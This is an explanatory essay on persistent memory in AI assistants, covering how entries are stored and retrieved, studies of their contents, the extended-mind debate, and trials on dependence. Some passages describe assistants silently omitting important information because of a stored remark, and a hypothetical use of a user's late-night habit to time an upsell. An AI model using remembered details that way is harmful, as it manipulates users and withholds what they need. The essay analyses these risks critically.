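# How persistent memory in AI assistants affects dependence, attachment and the risk of manipulation

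## What an assistant remembers and how

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The four best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, now have persistent memory, meaning they keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. Someone who mentions in March that she is vegetarian can ask for a dinner recipe in June and get one without meat. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a newer version of the feature, ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024, and the newer version has to work for hundreds of millions of people over several years of use.

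Companies have made larger promises about memory as the feature has developed, as the launch slogans collected in *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) show. In February 2024 OpenAI said memory "saves you from having to repeat information". By April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was writing that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". This larger promise causes more concern than saving people some typing. People might rely too heavily on an assistant that seems to know them, grow fond of it, hear their own opinions back from it, or give whoever runs it the means to steer them. It is an empirical question whether memory causes any of this, or whether warmth, flattery and months of daily use would do so anyway. Studying that question properly requires knowing what the software stores and where the stored text goes.

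### Text outside the model

Each assistant is built on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. The text it takes in for one reply, called the context, consists of the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change between replies, so an assistant can follow a conversation only because the software sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one. A new conversation has no earlier messages to send. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls Claude "stateless" in this condition.

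Companies also train models on users' chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information for this unless the user switches the setting off. But this training changes a model that all users share, and is not how ChatGPT remembers that a particular person is vegetarian.

Persistent memory is text that software saves outside the model and later puts back into the context. This is clearest when users move their memory from one company's assistant to another's. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes Google's tool for doing so. Gemini supplies a prompt, the user pastes it into the old assistant, and then pastes the resulting summary into Gemini. The user transfers about a page of prose and no part of the old model.

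Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models misuse memories, write the simplest design as a formula:

prompt = [all memory entries + new question]

In their notation, the prompt is p = [Mᵤ ‖ q], where Mᵤ is the set of memory entries {m₁, …, mₙ} for a user u, q is the new question, and the double bar means joining two pieces of text end to end. Each entry is one stored statement about the user. The model then generates a reply y from p, using its parameters θ. Only M has the subscript u. The parameters are the same for every user, so anything personal in the reply has to come from the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues add that, judging by system prompts that outsiders have extracted, deployed assistants usually work much like this, with a fixed block of memories at the start of each conversation.

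An invented user will make this easier to follow. Lena does not exist, and her assistant stands for no particular product. After some months of use, its memory holds five entries:

- Lena is allergic to shellfish.
- Lena believes that a herbal supplement cures her migraines.
- Lena separated from her partner in March.
- Lena writes mostly after midnight, when she cannot sleep.
- Lena is thinking of leaving her job.

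In the simplest design, if Lena asks for a pasta recipe, the model receives all five lines and then her question. The allergy should affect the answer, but nothing in the design prevents the other four lines from affecting it too.

### From conversation to context

A memory system has to fill that block of text and keep it in order. The process starts with extraction, in which software decides what to store from a conversation and how to word it. A language model usually does this too. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced extraction in chat logs that ChatGPT users had exported. While writing a reply, the model can call a tool named "bio" and pass it a sentence to keep. The log then records that the model's context has changed.

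Other systems extract memories in batches. Salesforce's *Memory Extraction*, the documentation for a business product, describes a process that runs when unprocessed messages take up about half of what the model can read at once, when a set time has passed since the last run, or when a session closes. Each run can produce a summary of the conversation and separate facts about the person, such as their name and role.

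The wording of a memory matters as much as the choice of what to store. Suppose Lena once wrote that her capsules were the only thing that had ever got rid of a migraine. "Believes that a supplement cures her migraines" is a fair entry. Changing it to "Takes a supplement that cures her migraines" would record her opinion as a medical fact. Extraction can introduce this kind of error.

Microsoft stores Microsoft 365 Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. ChatGPT and Claude store a saved entry separately from the chat it came from, so the entry can remain after the chat is deleted.

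Assistants also revise their stored memories over time. Microsoft says Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated details. When two statements conflict, the Salesforce system favours the newer one. OpenAI uses a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews many conversations and rewrites ChatGPT's stored memories. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after July to say that the user went.

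*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the feature that lets Gemini draw on a person's email and photos, acknowledges harder cases than a trip with a date. The model might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said she doesn't usually eat steak. If Lena and her partner got back together in August and she never mentioned it, her assistant would go on treating her as separated.

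Retrieval is the step in which software selects stored text for a new reply. Five entries are few enough that no selection is needed. Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but Venkatachary notes that one user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which software finds the pieces that seem relevant to the request, condenses them, and gives the model only those. Sometimes the model runs its own search, much as a person would search an inbox. Another method is dense retrieval, in which software converts the question and every stored passage into long lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage can be close in topic without being useful. If Lena asked what to do for a headache, the software would almost certainly bring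 up the supplement.

Before retrieving anything, an assistant determines whether to look at all. Gemini checks whether instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the request, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response; OpenAI says it looks for context when this is likely to improve the answer. The same question can therefore get a personal answer one day and a generic one the next, even if the user has changed nothing.

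In the last step, insertion, the software places the selected text in the context, usually among the company's instructions and before the conversation, where the user does not normally see it. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a bulleted list. Once inserted, the entries are like any other text in the prompt. Lena sees one line about pasta on her screen, but the model has received six. ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, in its web searches.

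### Kinds of memory

Lena's five entries look alike, but they could have been saved in different ways. Suppose she told the assistant to remember the allergy. She then knows that the entry exists and roughly what it says. Her separation came up while she was asking about a lease, and the system saved it because it looked useful. Dash and colleagues reproduce an example of this from OpenAI's documentation, in which a user mentions preferring "work life balance" and ChatGPT saves the remark without being asked.

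An assistant's record that Lena is thinking of leaving her job might draw on several messages. Software that rewrites a running summary as conversations accumulate could have inferred it from complaints about a manager, a question about notice periods and a half-finished CV. Summaries are easy to read and save space, but they make it harder to find the sentence behind a given claim. Software that searches old chats doesn't need a prepared statement about Lena, because it goes back to the original conversations when a question calls for them. This preserves her own words, along with everything else she said that night.

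Her midnight habit is at least partly an inferred trait. She may have mentioned the insomnia, but she didn't have to mention the hour, because messages carry timestamps. *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), includes a prompt that made ChatGPT print the profile it had compiled from a user's chat history. The profile's headings included "Helpful User Insights" and "User Interaction Metadata". Inferences can also go wrong in a way that quotations cannot. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent is only there out of love for their son.

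As of late 2026, each of the main assistants combines several of these. ChatGPT now keeps a continually updated summary and can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail; some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. Claude, by contrast, used to write one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours. For most users, it now saves separate topics during the conversation, either unprompted or when someone says "remember this". Paying users can also have it search their old chats.

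Anthropic has Claude leave health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory unless the user opts in. That default would exclude Lena's migraine entry. A strict reading would also exclude her shellfish allergy, the item on her list she would most want an assistant to have.

Gemini stores the instructions that users give it. When its Memory feature is on, it also uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights", along with a summary that the user can edit. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from those chats. Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory consists of saved memories, details inferred from chat history, and custom instructions.

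OpenAI went from a list to a summary, while Anthropic went from a summary to something like a list, which suggests that nobody has settled on the right design. These changes also mean that a finding about one product in one year may not hold for another product or year.

### What 2,050 entries contained

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT stores in memory by collecting data from 80 users, who had requested copies of their personal data from the company under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them. Companies' documentation is a poor guide to what assistants store because it describes intentions. The logs of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in all, from 1,058 conversations. In those conversations, ChatGPT wrote an entry after roughly one message in eleven.

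ChatGPT created 96% of the entries unprompted. Only 84 followed a user's request to save or change something, and those came from 25 participants. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". This method misses requests that use different words, and the trigger words they list are English, while 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in another language. The true share of requested entries may therefore be somewhat higher than 4%.

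The share of entries that users asked for is unlikely to be much higher, though. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella, 2026) analyzed a larger set of 12,112 entries from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan, and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6%. An AI model labelled the entries, and Garimella presents the work as a first pass. Still, analyses using two different methods both found that users ask for very little of what ChatGPT saves about them.

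Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of entries. Names and details of economic, social or cultural identity were the most common. The GDPR's narrower special categories, which include health, religion and political opinion, covered 7% of entries, and most of those concerned health. Still, 54% of participants had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information. These percentages are rough because the researchers had GPT-4o apply the legal definitions, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

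The study found psychological insights in 52% of entries, but it defined these broadly. Its categories come from research on how people understand other minds, and the largest, "desires", includes preferences of every kind and accounts for 73% of the psychological entries. A note that somebody likes short answers would seem to qualify. Other entries are intimate, such as one recording that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure in big career decisions. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries (about 7% of all entries) and beliefs in 11% (about 6%). This fits with Garimella's estimate that around 65% of entries hold nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Lena's file, with four delicate entries out of five, has a much higher share of them than a typical file.

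The last headline number, that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, is a measure of word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also occurred somewhere in the user's history. That history included earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT had worded, and when the researchers compared entries with only the message that triggered them, the figure fell to 47%. Their second test is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and mostly agreed with them.

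In one doubtful case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable guess that the user never confirmed. Some entries judged "unsupported" probably had good support in uploaded files that the judging model did not have access to. So the entries are mostly faithful to what people wrote, but they can still be untrue, since an entry can accurately record Lena's view of her supplement even if that view is wrong.

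The study's sample and scope limit how far its findings generalise. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, 58 of the 80 were men, and two-thirds were under 35. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and had to be willing to give researchers their private chats, which may well have deterred the people with the most to hide. The study also covers only ChatGPT, and only the entries saved through its "bio" tool. The four percentages are weak evidence about the continually rewritten summary that ChatGPT now offers, which is a different kind of memory.

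### Reliance, dependence, attachment and manipulation

People often don't distinguish between these four words in everyday speech, or in much of the commentary on AI. Suppose an assistant has a memory entry saying that Lena writes mostly after midnight, when she cannot sleep, and one night she asks it what to do about her sleeplessness.

Reliance is acting on or deferring to what an assistant says. For example, a user relies on an assistant when it suggests getting up at the same hour every day and she sets an alarm. This is fine if the advice is good. Reliance becomes over-reliance when the advice does not merit it, for instance if the assistant assures her that sleeping tablets are safe with her supplement and she takes them without asking a pharmacist.

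Dependence means finding it hard to do without the assistant, practically or emotionally. Lena could ignore every sleep tip the assistant gave her and still be dependent if she could no longer get through a bad night without opening the app.

Attachment is an emotional bond, which researchers measure by signs such as distress at separation. If the company closes the service and Lena is merely dependent on it, she will switch to an equally good one from another firm and carry on, but if she is attached, she will miss the old one. Psychologists dispute whether a bond with an AI can be attachment in the strict sense used for infants and parents, or for partners, but researchers can observe the distress either way.

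Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness or hiding its purpose rather than by giving reasons. The assistant can use the midnight entry openly by pointing out that Lena has mentioned sleeping badly and that coffee after four might be the cause. She can weigh that and reject it. It would be manipulation if the company instead used the entry to choose when to offer her a more expensive subscription, and did so at two in the morning, when she was tired and least inclined to argue, without telling her why the offer came then. It would still be manipulation if she felt no bond with the assistant and turned the offer down.

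Real memory files contain some signs of dependence. One entry in the study by Dash and colleagues describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. Garimella reports that among 577 users with three or more entries, 13.5% showed signs of relying on ChatGPT for financial advice, and 8% used it for mental-health support to a degree that the labelling model classified as dependency. These figures are based on what the software recorded and cannot establish that memory caused the reliance. The user who struggled to reach a doctor had other reasons to rely on ChatGPT, and someone who talks to an assistant every night for months may come to need it even if it remembers nothing between conversations. Isolating the effect of memory requires comparing people who use the same assistant equally often, some with memory and some without.

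## Whether the record can be part of the user's mind

Some philosophers hold that a record a person uses in the right way is literally part of her own memory, even if it sits on a company's servers. They would object that comparing users with and without assistant memory assumes the record is something outside the user that acts on her. If their view were true of Lena's five entries, she would need no more justification for relying on them than for relying on her own recollection, and anyone who altered them would be altering her mind.

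### Otto's notebook

According to the extended mind thesis, an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue for this in *The Extended Mind*, first for thinking and then for belief.

"The Extended Mind" uses the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. A player can rotate the shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, not just to position it. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, the implant's work would seem to be part of her thinking, and the button does the same job. We can't rule out the button just because it is outside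 her skull, since whether the mind stops at the skull is the question in dispute. The general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument to beliefs with the example of two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because he relies on his notebook just as she relies on her memory.

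Otto's actions are easier to explain if he already believes, before reading his notebook, that the museum is at the address written there. If he believed only that the address was in the notebook, explaining almost anything he does would need an extra step about the notebook, which is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. The twin's body and brain are just like Otto's, yet he walks to a different street, so the difference between their beliefs has to be in the notebooks.

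This is partly a proposal about how to use the word "believe". Clark and Chalmers decline to argue about whether ordinary speakers would say that Otto "believes" the address, and claim that the concept of belief explains more if it applies to him. A note to the paper lists them "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so they may not have been equally convinced.

Only some records qualify as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case: the notebook is a constant in his life, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They call the last requirement "arguable" because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering.

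A phone's contact list falls between Otto's notebook and Lena's assistant. It resembles the Filofax, a paper organiser that Clark and Chalmers discuss.

| Criterion | Otto's notebook | Lena's phone contacts | Lena's assistant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant presence | He rarely acts without it | She rarely calls anyone without it | She acts on most of these facts without opening the app |
| Easy access | He opens it and reads | She types a name | She can look up entries, but software picks the ones that shape a reply |
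| Automatic endorsement | He acts on what he reads | She dials without checking | She may trust the reply, but seldom sees the entry behind it |
| Past conscious endorsement | He wrote every line | She saved most of the numbers | The system wrote most entries unprompted |

### Where the assistant's memory differs

Constant presence requires use as well as availability. Clark and Chalmers are less inclined to count the contents of a Filofax among its owner's beliefs if she often answers "I don't know" without opening it. Lena always has her phone with her, but she avoids prawns in restaurants without consulting it. The record could still qualify even though she also remembers the fact. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, consider an Inga who could remember the address but looks it up anyway, and see no reason to treat her use of a notebook differently from Otto's. The test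 is which source guides her, and Lena relies on her own memory to avoid shellfish. The case for counting the record as part of her mind would be stronger for something she has forgotten, such as the reasons for staying in her job that she worked out with the assistant one night in May and now asks it to repeat.

Access to the assistant's memory is uneven. Retrieval software may find the user's reasons on Monday and miss them on Thursday. Clark and Chalmers describe a woman, Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They would hesitate to credit her with a belief if she had to struggle to retrieve it and got mixed results, though they wouldn't mind if she were merely slow.

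Endorsement raises a stranger problem, because Otto reads and accepts the notebook entry itself, whereas Lena reads a reply that an entry has already shaped. If the assistant recommends one-bedroom flats because it has an entry about her separation, she can accept or reject the recommendation, but she doesn't see the entry. Otto also already wants to go to the museum when he opens his notebook, but an assistant that gives advice can affect what its user wants to do. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) coin the word "midtended" for this kind of coupling, which they place closer to the formation of intentions than people's coupling with earlier tools.

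Most entries fail the past endorsement criterion, since the user didn't write them or ask for them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that a passing remark can be enough to create one. In its experiment, a user chatting about something mundane, such as organising a garage, briefly mentioned anxiety with numbers or forms, and the assistant then wrote its own notes. With four of the five models tested, at least 99% of the notes mentioned the remark, and with the fifth, 78% did. When the user made no such remark, at most 5% of the notes mentioned anything similar.

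Most of the models then left important information out of a later answer more often than they did with no earlier chat. The remark was clearly the cause only for DeepSeek. For the others, having any earlier chat may explain most of the effect. Still, the result shows how an entry can influence a reply by causing the model to omit information, which the user then cannot endorse or reject.

A defender could drop the requirement of past endorsement, since Clark and Chalmers don't insist on it. But then anything another person managed to put into a trusted record would become one of its owner's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information if someone had tampered with his notebook, but they give no firm answer.

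An assistant can give its user a false record without anyone breaking in. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes. Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in a cloud app. After the company upgrades the service, his free subscription shows him the city's ten most popular places instead, and he visits them believing they are his favourites. Osler adds an "LLM-Otto", who asks a chatbot with memory for his favourites. If the company moved old conversations behind a paywall, he might get generic suggestions and take them for recollections. The model could also invent a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" and generate a picture of him standing in it.

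Osler still regards LLM-Otto's remembering as highly integrated with the chatbot, because LLM-Otto uses it regularly, trusts it, gets answers tailored to him and remembers things that he couldn't remember alone. That seems right for LLM-Otto, but he is a favourable example because he asks about his own past.

### Whose memory it is

When Lena asks for a pasta recipe, by contrast, the model uses the entry about her shellfish allergy, which she already knew about. *REMORA* (2026), a paper about a voice-operated memory aid, distinguishes an AI agent's memory from a memory aid by purpose. The agent's memory serves the agent and nobody ever needs to inspect it, whereas a memory aid holds a record of the user's life, which the user must be able to read, correct and delete.

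ChatGPT and its competitors keep one store for both purposes, and their developers also have to decide whose statements go into it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the memory instructions of AI companions and assistants, and finds that one system, GAIA, accepts the user's own statements as evidence but excludes the assistant's, so that the assistant's guesses aren't later treated as facts about the person. Some companions store the software's interpretation of the user as knowledge, though the user never confirmed it. Such a record is more like a therapist's notes on a client than the client's diary, because the notes, though they may well be more perceptive, are not the client's memories.

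The record may instead be part of the assistant's mind. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) apply the 1998 criteria to AI agents, not to users. They argue that a store an agent can read in about 100 microseconds, at every step of its reasoning, could serve as its working memory, while one that takes about 110 milliseconds over a network is an outside service it consults. Speed alone isn't enough, though. In their tests, agents wrote to the fast store throughout a task but read from it only once, and Khan and Lipizzi don't count that as extended memory.

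Smart and colleagues raise a further obstacle, which they call the agency problem. They built a system called Digital Andy that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using passages from 58 of his publications. They ask whether its language model extends into the database of passages, as Otto's mind extends into his notebook, and conclude that it probably does not, because the model never looks anything up. A separate app searches the database and passes the results to the model. This is mainly the lead author's view, and the three acknowledge that they disagree about how much the problem matters. Newer systems avoid it by having the model decide when to search.

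The agency problem also applies to Lena, though the paper is not about users. She didn't ask for the midnight entry and may not know that the software used it. In one of the paper's examples, a man called George fetches Otto's information for him. If George does so at Otto's request, or watches Otto to anticipate what he will need, the information might still be part of Otto's memory, with George as one more component. Clark and Chalmers had already allowed that a trusted spouse or secretary could hold some of a person's beliefs. So Lena can delegate retrieval without losing her claim that the record is part of her mind, provided the software acts on her behalf.

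It is less obvious that Lena is at the centre of the system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that thinking remains "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". The review then considers the reverse, in which a machine is at the centre and people supply some of its parts. A skeptic could describe Lena's nightly conversations that way, as raw material for a profile that the company's software builds and uses.

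*MemoSync* (2026) describes a more encouraging example. The software developers in its study reorganised some of their record-keeping around an AI agent's memory and used its records to follow their own work. The paper says such memory gradually becomes part of people's extended cognition, but it doesn't test this claim against the criteria. Still, the developers are much more like Otto than Lena is, because they helped to shape the record and went back to it for their own purposes.

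Whether an entry counts as the user's memory therefore seems to depend on how it is used. When Lena asks what she decided about her job and the assistant repeats her reasons, the record serves as her memory, as Otto's notebook does for him. But the assistant is using a memory about her if it draws on those reasons, unasked, to adjust the tone of a reply about holiday plans.

### Objections to the thesis itself

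All of this assumes that an object can be part of a mind, which the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa deny. They argue that coupling an object to a mind, however tightly, shows only that the object affects the mind. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also hold that marks on paper mean something only because people read them in a certain way, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such convention.

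Clark replies that nobody claims a pencil can think, and that a neuron can't think by itself either. His test is whether the address in the notebook is ready to guide Otto's reasoning and behaviour in the way that Inga's memory is ready to guide hers. Khan and Lipizzi concede that no measurement of coupling can show that a store is part of a cognitive process, and claim only that it fills the same role. That will satisfy only functionalists, who think that a state counts as a belief because of the job it does.

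Assistant memory does not settle that dispute, but it gives critics an argument that the notebook does not. Otto's notebook contains the address of the museum, whereas Lena's file contains a description of a belief, "Lena believes that a herbal supplement cures her migraines". Her belief leads her to buy capsules, while the description affects how the assistant talks to her. Even a functionalist can say that the belief and the description have different functions, and that a file of such descriptions is no more part of Lena's mind than a good biography would be.

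Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, accepts that people think with a great deal of help from tools and from each other, but he sees this help as scaffolding, which supports a mind without being part of it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* draws a similar distinction: only defenders of the extended mind hold that some of what we call the environment is literally part of the mind. Sterelny also stresses that external tools are in a space that people share and sometimes contest. Anyone who picks up Otto's notebook can change the address in it, but nobody could alter Inga's memory of the address so easily. This is a reason to be warier of external records than of one's own memories, especially when a company maintains the record.

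Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, treats the yes-or-no question as a matter of degree. He proposes eight dimensions of integration between a person and a tool: information flow, reliability, durability, trust, procedural transparency, informational transparency, individualization and transformation. Procedural transparency is roughly how far a person can use the tool without thinking about it, informational transparency is how easily she can interpret what it contains, and transformation is how much using it changes her thinking. Osler also thinks in degrees, and contrasts Otto's notebook with a metro map that a visitor uses for a few days.

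Lena's assistant memory rates high on some of these dimensions and low on others. Individualization is extremely high, since every entry is about her. Information flows in both directions, she has used the assistant for months, and using it takes no effort. But retrieval is unreliable, and informational transparency is poor as long as she sees only the replies. A single combined score would hide the odd fact that the software adapts closely to Lena while she can see little of what it is adapting to. This approach seems the most useful of the three for comparing assistants, because it would reflect improvements a company could make, such as better retrieval or showing users which entries affected a reply.

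### Trust removes the check

Automatic endorsement is the hardest problem in applying the thesis to AI. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. If he asked a passer-by to confirm every address, the notebook would be one source among others and would no longer function as his memory. But the same trust means that a wrong address will send him to the wrong street.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) apply this point to language models in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They argue that because models make mistakes and tend to sound confident about them, people shouldn't endorse their output automatically, so anyone who uses a model well fails the criterion. A well-used model, they write, is "consulted, not extended". By this criterion, a careless user who believes whatever the assistant tells her comes closer to having it as part of her mind, so a tool isn't necessarily good for someone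 just because it is part of her mind.

A 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo, described in New Scientist, shows how this can go wrong even with a simple list. Volunteers memorised words and could type them out as a memory aid. The researchers secretly added a word to the typed lists, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been among the originals. They had good reason to trust lists they had typed themselves. Lena has less reason to trust her file, because software wrote it and outsiders may be able to plant entries in it, but she is also less likely to notice a change.

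One solution is to interpret "automatic" less strictly. People accept their own recollections by default, and drop them when they clash with something else. Inga would stop trusting her memory if she got to 53rd Street and found a car park. Default trust works well for a contact list too, because Lena finds out that a number is wrong when a stranger answers. It works less well for an assistant's memory. If extraction had turned her opinion of the supplement into a medical fact, the advice she got would match what she already thought, so she would have no reason to suspect a mistake. She would also struggle to catch errors about things she has forgotten, which are the things she most needs the record for.

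José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold avoid the problem with a concept that does not require automatic endorsement. They call an AI system an "AI extender" when it is so tightly coupled with a person's thinking that removing it would take away the abilities it provides. Someone who checks everything an extender produces could still lose those abilities without it. Osler lists some of their examples: systems that tag and sort a person's experiences so she can recall them, pick up words she failed to hear, or help her interpret other people's emotions.

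Margondai and colleagues prefer the concept of an extender because it draws attention to risks that a notebook doesn't have. An extender is capable and adapts to its user, so her own ability may decline, she may become dependent on it, and someone could manipulate her through it. But the concept is too permissive as an account of what belongs to a mind. Taking away a translator's dictionary also takes away some of her abilities, and few people would say the dictionary is part of her mind.

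Clark accepts that minds can extend into generative AI, but he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene". *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes this as a set of critical practices for ensuring that the thinking people delegate improves their own thinking instead of degrading it. On this view, people should be as discerning about what they delegate to AI as they are about what they let into their biological minds.

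Adhikari combines this with a scale of offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. The scale runs from using the tool to remember things while still doing the judging to handing over the judging too. Lena could ask the assistant when she first complained about her manager, or whether she is the kind of person who would regret resigning. It might answer both questions from the same entries. She can check the date against her emails, but if she lets the assistant tell her what kind of person she is, she gives up some of the judgement she would need to assess its answer. Hygiene also requires that she can see the entries, which depends more on the company than on her.

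### Supports that serve someone else

Checking for errors does not protect Lena when the company uses accurate information against her. A record used this way is what the philosophers Timms and Spurrett call hostile scaffolding, meaning tools or surroundings that undermine or exploit the user while serving someone else's interests. Most writing about scaffolding describes helpful examples, but Timms and Spurrett point out that the abilities that let people think with notebooks and signposts also let others exploit them. One of their examples is the electronic gambling machine, whose designers shape what the player sees and how she plays to keep her betting.

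Ordinary failures, such as getting Lena's birthday wrong, aren't hostile in this sense because nobody gains from them. The cloud app that replaces Otto's list would be hostile if the company had chosen the ten places because their owners paid to be included. Using Lena's midnight entry to decide when to offer her a more expensive subscription would clearly be hostile. But the assistant could also use the same entry to suggest that she put off her decision about the job until morning, so the memory itself is neither hostile nor benign.

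Companies have a motive for the hostile uses. Osler notes that platforms mix recommendations and advertising with people's stored memories, and often profit from it. None of Heersmink's eight dimensions measures whose interests a tool serves. A hostile tool would be more effective if it were highly integrated with its user.

### If someone alters the record

If some of Lena's record really is part of her mind, damaging it may injure her. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person, and Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos developed this idea into an argument about assault. Damaging someone's belongings is normally a lesser offence than injuring her, but if a device carries out some of her thinking, damaging it injures her. Carter and Palermos conclude that if cognition does extend into devices,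 the law should treat intentional harm to a suitably integrated device as a personal assault. Tearing the pages out of Otto's notebook would then be the same kind of harm as causing Inga's amnesia.

Their conclusion depends on how well the record is integrated into the user's thinking, so it would cover LLM-Otto's entries but not most of Lena's. By this argument, a hacker who rewrote LLM-Otto's list of favourite places would harm part of his mind as well as his data. Companies also merge, update and rewrite these records routinely, and if the records are parts of minds, each of those changes alters someone's memory. Consent might justify the changes, as it justifies surgery, but patients consent to surgery after a doctor has explained it, and users would need a similar explanation.

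If the entry about Lena's supplement were part of her mind, a company that deleted it because the claim is medically false would be removing one of her beliefs without asking her. It seems much more natural to say that the company would only be changing the information its software uses, and that Lena would believe in the capsules as firmly as before. This is some evidence that the entry was never part of her mind.

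Lena would still have grounds for complaint if no part of the record were in her mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding, anyone who systematically disrupts a person's active reasoning with it owes a justification in proportion to what they cut off. People already think a hospital wrongs a patient if it falsifies her notes, even though they don't think the notes are part of her mind.

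Harm can also come without a wrongdoer. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. If integration is a matter of degree, a company should owe more to users who are more integrated with its assistant. Shutting down an assistant that someone has used for a week is a minor inconvenience, but shutting down the one that stores the record of LLM-Otto's past would call for long notice and a copy he can use elsewhere.

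## Whether memory makes people rely more on an assistant

People who use an assistant heavily tend to depend on it more and also build up longer memory files, so it is hard to tell whether memory contributes to the dependence.

### Time spent with an assistant

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab shows the difficulty. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two synthetic voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants rated their emotional dependence from 1 to 5, using statements such as "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available".

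Participants who spent more time per day with ChatGPT were more dependent on it at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for dependence in the first week. The difference was small, about 0.1 points for each standard deviation of extra use. The average score was only 1.45 after a week and did not rise significantly after that. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so dependence may have led to longer use.

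The trial had no group without memory, so it can't show what effect memory had. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's report on the trial, lists memory as enabled for both the text and the voice accounts.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same trial, so its figures are not independent evidence. Among participants assigned personal topics, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% over the month, and preference for talking to an AI about them rose by 11.6%. With freely chosen topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. With impersonal topics, the changes were negligible.

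Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations because, they argue, it builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. They may be right, but this trial doesn't support the claim. The assistant also had memory with people who discussed impersonal topics, and their preferences barely changed.

Preferring an AI is also different from depending on one. Fang and colleagues found that, at average levels of use, people assigned personal topics were less emotionally dependent than people who chose their own topics, even though the personal-topic group's preferences had shifted the most.

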